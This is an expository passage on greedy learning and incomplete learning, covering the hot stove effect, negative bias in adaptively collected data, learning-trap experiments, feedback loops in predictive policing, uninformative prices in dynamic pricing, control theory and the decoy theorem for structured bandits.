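Never trying B is a mistake only if B is better, so the proof of linear regret also assumes, roughly, that B might have a very high success rate whatever A's rate is. This condition fails when every treatment has one of the same two possible rates, the case where Banks and Sundaram proved the greedy rule optimal.

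The guaranteed loss can also be very small. Suppose the doctor began with uniform priors and has since seen two cures and one failure with A. The formula then gives a guaranteed loss of about one cure per 10,000 patients. The true loss may be much higher, but the theorem establishes only that it grows in proportion to time.

### Bad luck lasts longer than good luck

Acting greedily also biases the learner's estimates downwards. If a treatment's first few patients happen to do well, the doctor keeps using it and its average falls towards the true rate, but if they happen to do badly, the doctor stops using it and the low estimate is never corrected.

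Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones as well. People and organizations often seem to dislike risk and change, which observers usually attribute to temperament or culture. Denrell and March proposed that the habit of repeating whatever has worked produces the same behaviour.

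In a simple example, one option always pays 0, and the other pays 2 or loses 1 with equal probability, for an average gain of 0.5. A greedy learner tries the second option and gives it up once its observed average falls below 0. Half of all learners lose on the first try and give up immediately. Others give up after later losses, so 62 percent eventually settle for the option that pays nothing and appear risk averse, even though they compare only averages.

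This can happen even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who choose an option less often when they think it is worse.

The same asymmetry affects anyone who later analyses the data. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, work out the smallest case, in which each arm gets one trial and the third trial goes to the arm with the higher average, or to the first arm if they are equal. Take A as the first arm, with the same cure rates of 60 and 40 percent. If A cures its first patient, it also gets the third, and its expected average is then 0.8. If A and B both fail, A again gets the third patient, and its expected average is 0.3. If A fails and B succeeds, A's average stays at 0. Overall, A's expected average is

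$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times (0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0) = 0.552,$$

which is 0.048 below its true rate. The shortfall comes entirely from the unlucky start in the two-arm trap. That start has a probability of 0.16, and one more patient would have raised A's average by 0.3 in expectation. B's average is also 0.048 too low.

Nie and colleagues prove that every arm's observed average falls below its true mean in expectation if better results make the learner more likely to choose that arm again. With three or more arms, they also assume that an arm's results don't affect the choice among the others. Epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and a UCB method all meet these conditions, so deliberate exploration doesn't remove the bias, though it does help with the best arm. In simulations with three arms and 500 rounds, the best arm's bias soon disappeared under UCB but levelled off under the greedy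 rule, because some greedy runs had abandoned that arm after poor results.

The theorem applies to plain averages. A Bayesian with a correct prior has no such bias on average, because the prior pulls estimates based on few data back towards realistic values. But a greedy Bayesian can still get stuck, as shown above.

### Experiments on people

People aren't purely greedy learners, but a lab experiment can test how often they still get stuck in this way. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) had 88 students play a computer game about beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Eating a bean either added 10 units of energy or took away 10. Players saw 36 beans three times each and learned a bean's effect only if they ate it. Afterwards, they sorted beans into good and bad without feedback, classifying 77 percent of the bad beans correctly but only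 61 percent of the good ones.

This could simply mean that bad experiences are more memorable. To test this, Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students, in which half the players also saw what each rejected bean would have done. The difference between good and bad beans was large for players who saw only the effects of beans they accepted, and it disappeared for those who saw everything. Missing information therefore explains the difference better than a stronger memory for losses. In two further experiments, a change in framing or in the payoffs led some players to accept more beans, and those players showed a smaller difference.

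Players also tended to judge beans they had never seen as bad. This bias had a different cause, since it appeared even with full feedback.

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) studied what Rich and Gureckis call a *learning trap*, a stable false belief that survives long experience. Players chose whether to harvest honey from cartoon bees. The bees varied in four features, such as number of legs and body pattern, and only those with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. A friendly bee gave 1 point and a dangerous one took away 3. Fewer than a quarter of the players who learned about a bee only by approaching it worked out the full rule. Most relied on just one of the two warning features and avoided every bee that had it. In a set of 16 bees, that simpler rule earns 8 points, while the full rule earns 12.

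This trap does not depend on chance, because the same kind of bee always has the same effect. Players meet a few dangerous bees, blame one feature, and then avoid the friendly bees that share it. Most players who received feedback on every bee learned the full rule.

Later experiments have reproduced the trap, though not always at the same strength. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, tested 215 adults. When feedback depended on approaching and most bees were friendly, 39 percent used a one-feature rule at the end. When the payoffs were reversed, so that three quarters of the bees took away 1 point and the rest gave 3, the odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high, possibly because frequent losses made people pay more attention and try more combinations.

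In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) varied the order in which 456 people met the first 24 bees. In the misleading order, players met friendly bees with one of the warning features before the first dangerous bee, but met friendly bees with the other feature only after it. In the helpful order, they met every type of friendly bee before the first dangerous one. The table gives the share of players who used each rule in the final test.

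| Feedback | Order of the first bees | Full rule | One-feature rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On every bee | Random | 72% | 5% |
| On every bee | Misleading | 72% | 8% |
| On every bee | Helpful | 84% | 4% |
| Only after approaching | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Only after approaching | Misleading | 40% | 43% |
| Only after approaching | Helpful | 54% | 29% |

The misleading order doubled the use of one-feature rules when players got feedback only on the bees they approached, but made little difference when they got feedback on every bee. With a random order and feedback only on approached bees, 48 percent of players learned the full rule, about twice the share in the original experiment. These bees varied in three features instead of four, which may have made the task easier.

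The evidence from simpler tasks is less consistent. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave people two bags with identical mixtures of coloured balls. Of the first 16 draws, 12 came from one bag and 4 from the other, and this imbalance alone led people to believe that the mixtures differed. They then made 84 free choices. In a study with 300 people, where the balls either paid out or did nothing, the false belief had faded by the end. In a study with 301 people, where the balls either cost money or did nothing, it faded if losses were common, but if losses were rare, people still thought the bags differed by 7 percentage points.

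A greedy learner would show part of this pattern. When the favoured bag seldom disappoints, its average rarely falls far enough to make the other bag look better. But the same reasoning predicts a lasting bias when wins are common, and in that case the remaining difference was only 4 points and not statistically significant. The gap between 4 and 7 points is too small to show that losses work differently from gains. The mistake also did no harm, since the bags were the same.

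Missing feedback only partly explains why people are slow to notice that an option has improved. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants who saw only their own results chose the better option 44 percent of the time after a change for the better and 67 percent after a change for the worse. With full feedback, the figures were 52 and 64 percent, so about half of the difference remained.

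Age seems to matter as well. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and early school-age children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap, and understood its structure better.

### Institutions that see only the outcomes they allowed

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose it needs a repayment rate of 85 percent to break even, and one group of applicants would repay 90 percent of the time. If the bank believes the rate is 80 percent, it rejects the whole group and gets no evidence that it is wrong. If it instead believed that a group with a true rate of 80 percent would repay 90 percent of the time, it would lend to them, and the defaults would correct its estimate.

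Bail decisions have the same structure. When a judge releases a defendant who then fails to appear in court, the mistake is visible, but nobody finds out when a detained defendant would have appeared. A judge or computer model that learns only from released defendants can therefore correct excessive leniency towards a type of defendant more easily than excessive caution.

Police create a different problem when they assign patrols by total recorded incidents. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, and a patrol in either records an incident on half the days. Past records show 11 incidents in the first district and 10 in the second. If the police send one patrol a day to the district with the higher total, it always goes to the first. After 100 days the totals are about 61 and 10, and the first district appears to have six times as much crime.

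*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why predictive policing systems keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Incidents reported by residents weaken this feedback loop but don't eliminate it. The paper also shows how to change the system's input data so that the system can learn the true rates.

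The loop can reinforce existing discrimination. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes research by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on PredPol, a widely used program that predicts where crime will occur. They found it marked predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots. Arrests there then become new training data, which leads to more policing of the same neighbourhoods.

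The doctor's overestimates correct themselves because the doctor divides cures by patients. Police who rely on totals don't get this correction, because each patrol can only add to a district's count. If they divided incidents by patrols, the first district's figure would settle at its true rate. But if they then always chose the district with the higher rate, they would face the doctor's original problem, because a district where the first few patrols happened to find nothing might never be patrolled again.

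## Pricing and control: actions that stop being informative

A doctor who stops using treatment A learns nothing more about it, because results from treatment B carry no information about A. A seller's sales can be more informative. If demand falls along a straight line as the price rises, sales at any one price are evidence about the whole line. But a greedy seller can still settle on the wrong price permanently, even while sales match the seller's forecasts.

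### A price at which both demand curves agree

Suppose a seller knows that average daily demand at price $p$ is either $12-2p$ or $6-0.5p$, with random variation of the same size around both lines. The best price is 3 on the first line and 6 on the second, and in either case it would earn 18 a day. The seller gives the first line a probability of 1/3, so expected demand is

$$\tfrac13(12-2p)+\tfrac23(6-0.5p)=8-p.$$

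Expected revenue, $p(8-p)$, is highest at a price of 4, where the seller expects to sell 4 units and earn 16.

At that price both lines predict sales of 4, so any result is equally likely under both and the probability stays at 1/3. A price with this property is an *uninformative price*. The seller therefore keeps the price at 4 and loses 2 a day forever, a ninth of the possible revenue. The seller is acting as if demand were $8-p$, which is a decoy because its best price is wrong but it predicts sales at that price correctly.

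Few sellers would start with a belief of exactly 1/3, but a seller's belief can drift there. A seller who starts at 1/2 charges 3.6. At that price the lines predict sales of 4.8 and 4.2, so the seller learns a little each day. Once the belief is close to 1/3, each day's sales multiply its distance from 1/3 by about $1+Z/\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of daily demand and $Z$ is the day's random shock measured in standard deviations. If σ is 2, a shock of +1 multiplies the distance by 1.5 and a shock of −1 multiplies it by 0.5. Together, one shock of each kind leaves three quarters of the distance, and ten of each leave about 6 percent. As the belief approaches 1/3, the price approaches 4 and the seller learns less from each day's sales.

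*Bayesian dynamic pricing policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2012) analyses a seller who offers each customer a price in turn and sees only whether they buy. One of two known demand curves is true, and under mild assumptions they cross at a single price. The greedy price then converges either to the true best price or to the crossing point, each with positive probability. McLennan (1984) had already extended Rothschild's result on optimal sellers to a continuous range of prices, showing that a seller who plans ahead and discounts the future can also end up at the crossing point.

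With only two candidate curves, the seller in the example can fix this cheaply by charging 3.5 instead of 4, which costs 0.25 a day by the seller's estimate. Expected sales at that price are 5 under one line and 4.25 under the other. After 64 days, average sales have a standard error of 0.25, so the two predictions are three standard errors apart and the seller can be fairly sure which line is true. The experiment costs about 16 in total, which the seller recovers in eight days at the right price. Harrison and colleagues prove that a policy which always keeps the two predictions a minimum distance apart finds the true curve exponentially fast. They also describe two modified greedy policies whose total loss stays below a constant however long the seller trades.

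### When both the level and the slope are unknown

Few sellers can narrow demand down to two lines. A more common method, *greedy iterated least squares*, is to fit a line to past prices and sales by least squares, charge the price that would be best if that line were true, and refit after the next sale. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, cite a Boston Consulting Group report that greedy pricing is common in many industries and that pricing executives usually don't experiment.

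If the line can have any level and any slope, there is a decoy for almost every price. Suppose the true line is $12-2p$. If the seller charges $p$ and sells $D$ units on average, the line through $(p, D)$ with slope $-D/p$ has its highest revenue at $p$. The table gives some examples.

| Line the seller believes | Best price on that line | Sales predicted | True average sales | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
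| $16-4p$ | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| $12-2p$ (true) | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| $8-p$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| $4.8-0.5p$ | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 11.5 |

Researchers first encountered this problem in medicine. Anderson and Taylor (1976) studied a doctor who adjusts a drug's dose to bring patients' responses to a target. They conjectured from simulations that iterated least squares would find the right dose. Lai and Robbins disproved the conjecture in 1982. In their model, the average response is a linear function of the dose with unknown intercept and slope, and the dose must stay within fixed limits. With positive probability, the doses converge to one of the limits even though the right dose lies between them.

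Suppose the average response equals the dose, the target is 5, and doses must lie between 4 and 6. The doctor gives the first patient a dose of 4 and, by chance, sees a response of 7. The second patient gets a dose of 6 and has a response of 6. The fitted line slopes downward, so the doctor wrongly concludes that higher doses lower the response, and keeps giving the maximum of 6. Later responses average 6, which matches the line's prediction at that dose. To correct the slope, the doctor would have to give another patient a lower dose, but never does.

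Borkar and Varaiya had found a more general version in 1979. Their system moves at random among states, with probabilities that depend on the controller's action and on an unknown parameter. At each step, the controller finds the parameter value that best fits the data and takes the action that would be right if that value were true. If the parameter has finitely many possible values, the estimate converges, but sometimes to a false value. The false and true values then predict the same behaviour under the control that would be right for the false value, though they may predict different behaviour under every other control. For example, suppose a machine breaks down on 10 percent of days at either speed, but its operator believes the rate is 10 percent at low speed and 50 percent at high speed. The operator runs it slowly, sees breakdowns on 10 percent of days as expected, and has no reason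 to revise the belief about high speed.

Den Boer and Zwart showed in 2014 that greedy pricing can fail in the same way, with linear regret, when the demand model has two unknown parameters.

Keskin and Zeevi (2018), in *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, show that the greedy rule can settle on a wrong estimate even without limits on the permitted dose or price, which the analyses by Lai and Robbins and by den Boer and Zwart had suggested were the cause. In their main example, the average response is $\theta x$, where $x$ could be the change from a standard dose whose effect the doctor already knows. The right change is $\theta-1$, so the doctor changes the next patient's dose by the current estimate of θ minus 1. If the estimate reaches 1, the doctor returns to the standard dose, and the responses no longer contain any information about θ. With θ set to 2.5 and a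 noise standard deviation of 3, the estimate converged to 1 in 20 percent of 2,000 simulated series of 10,000 patients each. Keskin and Zeevi also prove that the greedy rule always finds θ if the doctor can rule out in advance every estimate that would lead back to the standard dose.

Estimates can still settle at 1 when θ changes over time. In a second simulation, θ rose slowly from 2.5 for 2,000 patients, fell back for the next 2,000, and so on. Again 20 percent of the estimates settled at 1, because a change in θ has no visible effect while $x$ is zero. The greedy rule recovers if θ drifts away from 1 fast enough, or if the doctor uses only a suitably chosen stretch of recent data. When recent doses have all been close to standard, an estimate based on them alone is very noisy, and the noise moves the next dose away from the standard one.

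### Failure with probability one

These results show that a greedy learner may fail, and *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that for many decision rules failure is certain. The decision-maker in the paper knows that the outcome is $\alpha+\beta x$ plus normal noise, starts with a normal prior that excludes no values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and updates by Bayes' rule. The action $x$ is a smooth function of the resulting belief.

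The theorem also requires the action to change when a change in belief tilts the line around the current action, leaving the prediction there the same. The greedy price meets this condition. If a seller who charges 4 comes to believe in a steeper line through the same point, the best price falls. Under these conditions, for almost every true line, the estimated slope converges to a wrong value with probability one. A decision-maker who understands the rule can work this out before the first observation.

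The reason is similar to the one in the example with two demand lines. Random factors multiply the distance between the next price and the average of past prices, and on balance they shrink it. As information accumulates, the factors move closer to 1 and the shrinking slows, but Kaji and colleagues show that it never slows enough for the seller to learn the true slope.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the error. A seller who starts with plenty of data from varied prices could end up very close to the truth. But the price will still be wrong, because only the true line in the table above has its best price at 3. The seller therefore keeps losing a little on every sale.

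A rule that aims for a target, like the one Anderson and Taylor's doctor follows, is an exception. If the prediction at the current dose is already on target, changing the line's slope without changing that prediction gives the doctor no reason to change the dose. Kaji and colleagues find that such rules can be likely to learn the truth. This may explain why Anderson and Taylor's simulations looked promising, and why Lai and Robbins found that the rule failed at the limits of the dose range.

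Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* for a seller who values information and maximizes expected discounted profit, at every discount factor below one. As the seller becomes more certain, the benefit of another experiment eventually becomes too small to justify the price changes that full learning requires. Both papers assume that information comes only from the seller's own choices, and Kaji and colleagues note that outside data or natural variation could change the result.

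### Keeping past prices spread out

The least-squares formula shows what a greedy seller lacks. The uncertainty in the estimated slope depends on the spread of past prices around their average $\bar p_t$,

$$J_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}(p_s-\bar p_t)^2.$$

The slope estimate converges to the true slope only if $J_t$ grows without limit. A price at distance $d$ from the average of earlier prices adds about $d^2$ to $J_t$, and a price equal to that average adds nothing.

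Keskin and Zeevi (2014) propose changing the greedy price only when it is too close to the average of past prices. If the greedy price in period $t$ is within $\kappa t^{-1/4}$ of that average, the seller moves it out to that distance, where $\kappa$ is a constant the seller chooses. With $\kappa = 1$, the minimum distance is 0.5 in period 16 and 0.1 in period 10,000. Den Boer and Zwart's own remedy, *controlled variance pricing*, is similar.

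Keskin and Zeevi prove that this rule has regret of at most order $\sqrt T\log T$, and that no policy can guarantee less than order $\sqrt T$ over all the possible demand lines. A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Revenue is nearly flat around the best price, so a price that is off by $d$ loses revenue proportional to $d^2$. A forced move of $t^{-1/4}$ therefore loses about $t^{-1/2}$, which adds up to about $2\sqrt T$ over $T$ periods. The moves make $J_t$ grow like $\sqrt t$, so the squared error in the estimated best price is about $1/\sqrt t$, which also adds up to about $2\sqrt T$. Smaller moves would reduce the first loss but increase the second.

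If the true demand line is $12-2p$ and the greedy price is already near 3, the forced moves cost about 400 in revenue over 10,000 days, in addition to the cost of estimation errors. A seller stuck at a price of 4 would lose 20,000 over the same period.

The exact schedule matters less than the total amount of experimentation. Keskin and Zeevi get the same guarantee by charging two fixed test prices in a number of periods that grows like $\sqrt T$. Testing in a constant share of periods gives linear regret, as a fixed ε does in epsilon-greedy. A firm with several products also has to vary its prices in different directions, because if it always raised and lowered them together, it would never learn how the price of one product affects sales of another.

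A seller loses less revenue while learning if it already knows average sales at one price, perhaps from having charged it for years. Keskin and Zeevi call this the *incumbent price*. Only the slope is then unknown, and sales at any other price give information about it. If the best price differs from the incumbent one, the seller can charge the best price every day and keep learning, whereas a seller who knows neither the level nor the slope has to keep moving away from the best price. The lowest achievable regret therefore falls from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\log T$.

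The greedy rule can still fail in this easier problem, because a bad estimate can lead the seller back to the incumbent price. Keskin and Zeevi simulated a case with an incumbent price of 1 and a best price of 1.1, and greedy regret grew linearly. A seller permanently stuck at 1 would lose less than 1 percent of revenue, so the mistake would be hard to notice. Staying a small and shrinking distance away from the incumbent price reduces regret to order $\log T$.

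If the seller instead knew how many units customers would take at a price of zero, the greedy rule would work without added exploration, because the uninformative price would be zero and no seller who wants revenue would charge it.

### When circumstances move the best price

Prices can also vary because circumstances change. Suppose the seller who believes demand follows the line $8-p$ learns each morning whether a local festival will add 2 units to demand at every price. On ordinary days the seller charges 4 and sells 4, as predicted. On festival days the believed line is $10-p$, so the seller charges 5 and expects to sell 5. But festival-day sales will average 4 if the true ordinary-day line is $12-2p$, and 5.5 if it is $6-0.5p$. The seller discovers the error just by charging the price that seems best each day.

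Qiang and Bayati (2016), in *Dynamic Pricing with Demand Covariates*, study a firm that sees information of this kind before setting each price, must learn how the information affects demand, and knows average demand at an incumbent price. They prove that greedy least squares then has regret of order $\log T$ without deliberate variation in prices. They also find that covariates can make the greedy rule work in the original problem, where the firm has no incumbent price, even if the covariates have no effect on demand. This is probably because the firm never estimates their effect as exactly zero, so its prices keep changing with them. The covariates must keep varying, and according to *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021), Qiang and Bayati's proof requires them to behave much like independent draws.

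Changes in cost can have the same effect. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2016) considers an electricity company that pays customers to use less power at peak times. The company's best offer rises by half of any increase in the wholesale price of electricity. If the wholesale price changes by at least a fixed amount every day and the company updates its estimates only every second day, regret grows no faster than $\log^2 T$ without deliberate experiments. Khezeli and Bitar call this "costless exploration". Halving the minimum change quadruples the main term of the bound. In their simulation of 1,000 customers over 10,000 days with a constant wholesale price, the greedy offers converged to the wrong value and regret grew linearly.

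Limited stock can also make prices vary. Suppose a seller believes that each customer will buy at price $p$ with probability $1-p$, and two more customers will come before the remaining stock becomes worthless. With two units left, the best price is 0.5 for both customers. With one unit left, it is 0.625 for the first customer, because a unit that the first customer doesn't buy can still go to the second. Den Boer and Zwart (2015) showed that in repeated selling seasons with limited stock, prices close to the best ones vary enough to reveal demand. A slightly modified greedy rule then has regret of order $\log^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of seasons.

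Such variation helps only if it changes an action that affects what the seller can learn. Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, simulates an online florist with a limited stock of flowers each season. The florist bids for search-engine advertisements and discounts bouquets bought with a vase. Some visitors arrive without advertising, so sales continue even if the florist bids nothing. But a bid of zero gives no information about how many clicks a higher bid would bring. A florist who thinks that bids hardly affect clicks will bid zero at every stock level.

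In one test, clicks responded well to bids, but the florist initially gave this only a 2 percent probability. The greedy florist never placed a bid and lost more than half of the possible revenue in every season. Under Thompson sampling, the florist eventually bid, because the method sometimes acts on the less likely belief. When the method drew from the florist's beliefs once per season, the first bid came after 50 seasons on average, as expected from a 2 percent chance each time. Drawing again in every period of the season shortened the wait to about three seasons.

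The florist's prior was deliberately pessimistic, and the greedy rule did better elsewhere. In a strong market, where greedy plans kept producing useful data, the greedy rule lost 11 dollars over 500 seasons, while Thompson sampling with a draw in every period lost 25. Averaged over all the simulated markets, the greedy rule lost 74 dollars and Thompson sampling lost 34.

### Linear-quadratic control

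Engineers also estimate a system and then act as if the estimate were correct. Their standard test case is *linear-quadratic control*, which Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain in detail. The state $s_t$ measures how far the system is from its target, and the action $a_t$ pushes it back:

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+\text{noise}.$$

The cost of each step rises with the squares of the state and the action. If $A$ and $B$ are known, the best action is a fixed multiple of the current state.

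The noise constantly moves the state, but it doesn't provide enough variation, because the action always moves with the state. Suppose the true system has $A=1$ and $B=1$, and each step costs $s^2+a^2$. The best action is then $-0.618s$. A controller with the estimates $A=0.8$ and $B=0.6$ instead chooses $-0.5s$ and predicts that the next state will average $0.8s-0.3s=0.5s$. The true average is $s-0.5s$, also $0.5s$, so no amount of data from this controller will correct its estimates, and the long-run cost stays 3 percent above the minimum.

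The extra cost is only three percent, even though the estimate of $A$ is off by a fifth and that of $B$ by two fifths. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that once the estimates are close enough to the truth, the extra cost grows only with the square of their error. In the example, halving the error in the controller's multiple, from 0.118 to 0.059, cuts the extra cost to less than a quarter of its previous size. They also show that treating the estimates as exact performs better than earlier methods that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates. This guarantee applies to a controller who collects data first and then uses one fixed rule, so it doesn't explain how a controller who learns while operating gets good estimates.

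A controller who knows neither $A$ nor $B$ can add random noise to the actions, so that the state and the action no longer move exactly together and their effects can be estimated separately. If the variance of the noise shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, the noise and the estimation errors each add regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, as in pricing. Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that this method is close to the best possible, because no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than about $\sqrt T$ when $A$ and $B$ are both unknown.

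The controller doesn't need the added noise if it already knows $A$ or $B$. If it knows $B$, it can subtract the effect of each action and estimate $A$ from what remains, because the system's own noise keeps moving the state. If it knows $A$, it can estimate $B$ in the same way, as long as the actions aren't close to zero. In the example, a controller that knows $A=1$ and sees the state halve on average after an action of $-0.5s$ can conclude that $B=1$.

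Cassel, Cohen and Koren proved in 2020 that regret can then grow as slowly as a power of $\log T$. When $B$ is the unknown part, their result requires every control, and every combination of controls, to vary with the state under the best rule. If any control or combination stays close to zero in every state, the controller learns little about its effect, and regret of order $\sqrt T$ is again unavoidable in the worst case.

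## A general test for success or failure in structured problems

In the pricing and control examples, the learner got stuck because a false model recommended an action and correctly predicted its results. Slivkins and colleagues prove that, when the number of possible models is finite, the greedy rule can fail permanently only if such a model exists. They also prove that whenever one exists, the rule fails with positive probability. Anyone who can list the possible models can therefore check whether the greedy rule can fail without running the learner.

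### Reward structures, decoys and self-identifiability

A *reward function* gives the mean reward of every arm. A *reward structure* is the set $\mathcal F$ of reward functions that the learner considers possible. The true function $f^*$ belongs to this set, but the learner doesn't know which member it is. Feldman's doctor knows the two cure rates but not which treatment has which, so the structure has two members, (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5).

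Let $a^*$ be the truly best arm. A *decoy* is a function $f_{\text{dec}}$ in the structure whose own best arm, $a_{\text{dec}}$, satisfies

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*).$$

A suboptimal arm is *self-identifiable* if knowing its true mean reward is enough to tell that it is suboptimal. In other words, every function in the structure that gives the arm this mean makes some other arm best. The problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal arms are.

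A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If there is a decoy, the arm that is best under the decoy is suboptimal under the true rewards, but we can't tell this from the arm's mean because the mean is the same under both. Conversely, if we can't tell from some suboptimal arm's mean that the arm is suboptimal, then some function in the structure matches that mean and makes the arm best, so that function is a decoy.

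Whether a decoy exists depends on the true function as well as on the structure. Suppose an established treatment cures 50 percent of patients, and a new one cures either 70 or 30 percent. If the true rate is 70 percent, the function (0.5, 0.3) is a decoy, because it ranks the established treatment first and gives that treatment's correct cure rate. A doctor who tries each treatment once has a 30 percent chance of seeing the new one fail, in which case the doctor concludes that its rate is 30 percent and never uses it again. If the true rate is 30 percent, there is no decoy, because a doctor misled by an early cure keeps using the new treatment and learns its true rate. The doctor can't know in advance which case applies, so the greedy rule is guaranteed to be safe only if no function in the structure has a decoy.

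Feldman's doctor is safe in both cases, because a treatment that cures 30 percent must be the worse one. The same holds for any two arms whose means add up to a known total. If the total is 1 and one arm's mean is 0.3, the other's must be 0.7.

A problem can be self-identifiable even if knowing one arm's mean reward isn't enough to identify the true reward function. Slivkins and colleagues give an example with three possible functions, (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (7, 6, 5), of which the first is true. A learner who knows that the first arm has a mean of 2 can't tell the first two functions apart, but in both of them another arm has a higher mean, so the learner switches arms. If the learner then tries the second arm, its mean of 1 leaves only the true function.

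### The theorem

The theorem covers problems with $K$ arms, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and finitely many possible functions, each with a single best arm. The result depends on the *function gap* $\Gamma(f)$, the smallest nonzero difference between $f$ and any other function in the structure on any arm. For Feldman's doctor, the gap is 0.2.

If the problem is self-identifiable, a greedy learner who starts with any $T_0$ warm-up observations has expected regret

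$$\mathbb E[R(t)] \le T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma(f^*)}\right)^2 O(\log t).$$

If there is a decoy and the warm-up consists of one observation of each arm, the learner chooses the decoy arm in every later round with some probability $p_{\text{dec}} > 0$. Expected regret is then linear:

$$\mathbb E[R(t)] \ge (t-T_0)\; p_{\text{dec}}\,\bigl(f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\bigr).$$

Most bandit theorems describe the worst problem in a class. This one gives a verdict on every single problem that meets its assumptions.

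### Why the greedy rule succeeds without a decoy

Picking the function with the smallest squared error is the same as minimizing

$$\sum_a N(a)\,\bigl(\bar r(a) - f(a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of times the learner has tried arm $a$ and $\bar r(a)$ is its average reward. With high probability, each average lies within about $\sqrt{\log t/N(a)}$ of the true mean. Each arm then adds at most about $\log t$ to the true function's error, so the true function's total is at most about $K\log t$.

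Suppose the learner has tried a suboptimal arm $a$ more than a large multiple of $K\log t/\Gamma^2$ times. The arm's average reward is then within $\Gamma/2$ of its true mean. Any function with a different mean for $a$ is wrong by at least $\Gamma$, so it is at least $\Gamma/2$ from the average. This arm alone adds at least $N(a)\,\Gamma^2/4$ to that function's error, which exceeds the true function's total error. The learner must therefore pick a function that has the right mean for $a$, even if it is wrong about other arms.

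By self-identifiability, every function with the right mean for $a$ ranks another arm first, so the learner doesn't choose $a$. Each suboptimal arm gets at most about $K\log t/\Gamma^2$ trials, and summing over the $K$ arms gives the bound.

### How a decoy traps the learner

Suppose a website has two design features, each either on (+1) or off (−1). The four designs are the arms (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each feature has an unknown weight, and a design's mean reward is the sum of its settings times their weights, which makes this a *linear bandit*. The true weights are (0.6, 0.2), and the table compares them with the false weights (0.2, −0.2).

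| Design | True mean reward | Prediction from the false weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.8 | 0 |

The best design has both features on. Under the false weights, the design with the second feature off looks best, and its predicted reward of 0.4 matches its true reward. The false weights are a decoy, and only the first and last designs could expose the error.

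Slivkins and colleagues prove that the learner can get stuck by combining two independent events. In the first, the warm-up result of every other design falls within $\Gamma/2$ of the decoy's prediction. If the weights are multiples of 0.2, the gap is 0.2, so the single result from (1, 1) must fall between −0.1 and 0.1, which has a probability of about 6 percent. In the second, the running average of (1, −1) stays within 0.1 of its true mean forever. When both events happen, no function in the structure is closer than the decoy to any design's average, so the decoy always has the smallest squared error. The learner then chooses (1, −1), which leaves the other averages unchanged, and the same reasoning applies in the next round.

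It remains to show that the second event has positive probability. Slivkins and colleagues do this by choosing a noise level small enough for the gap, although their model fixes the noise level at 1. The conclusion still holds at 1. With some tiny probability, the first few thousand results all fall very close to 0.4, and after that many results, later noise is unlikely ever to move the average by 0.1.

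These two events are sufficient for failure but far from necessary, so the proof greatly understates the risk. The theorem's lower bound on the failure probability is $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2)}$, or $e^{-100}$ with four designs, a gap of 0.2 and the hidden constant set to one.

A direct calculation gives a very different figure if the weights can be any real numbers. The learner then needs only two estimates, $\hat u$ for the sum of the weights and $\hat v$ for their difference. It chooses (1, −1) as long as $\hat v$ is greater than $|\hat u|$, and results from that design never change $\hat u$. The true sum is 0.8, but the warm-up provides only two observations of it, and their average lies between −0.4 and 0.4 about 24 percent of the time. In some of those cases, $\hat v$ stays above $|\hat u|$ forever. At least 5 percent of all learners get stuck on (1, −1) from the start, so the expected loss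 over 10,000 rounds is at least 200.

### Linear, Lipschitz and polynomial rewards

The website's decoy comes from a general method. The method starts with the best arm in a linear bandit and reverses the setting with the smallest weight. It then uses false weights that favour the resulting arm and whose absolute values add up to that arm's true mean reward. If the weights are multiples of 0.01, this works for 97 percent of all pairs of weights. It fails for (0.6, 0.6), for example, because (1, −1) has a mean reward of zero. The best arm in this structure always has a positive mean reward, so a mean of zero shows that (1, −1) is not the best.

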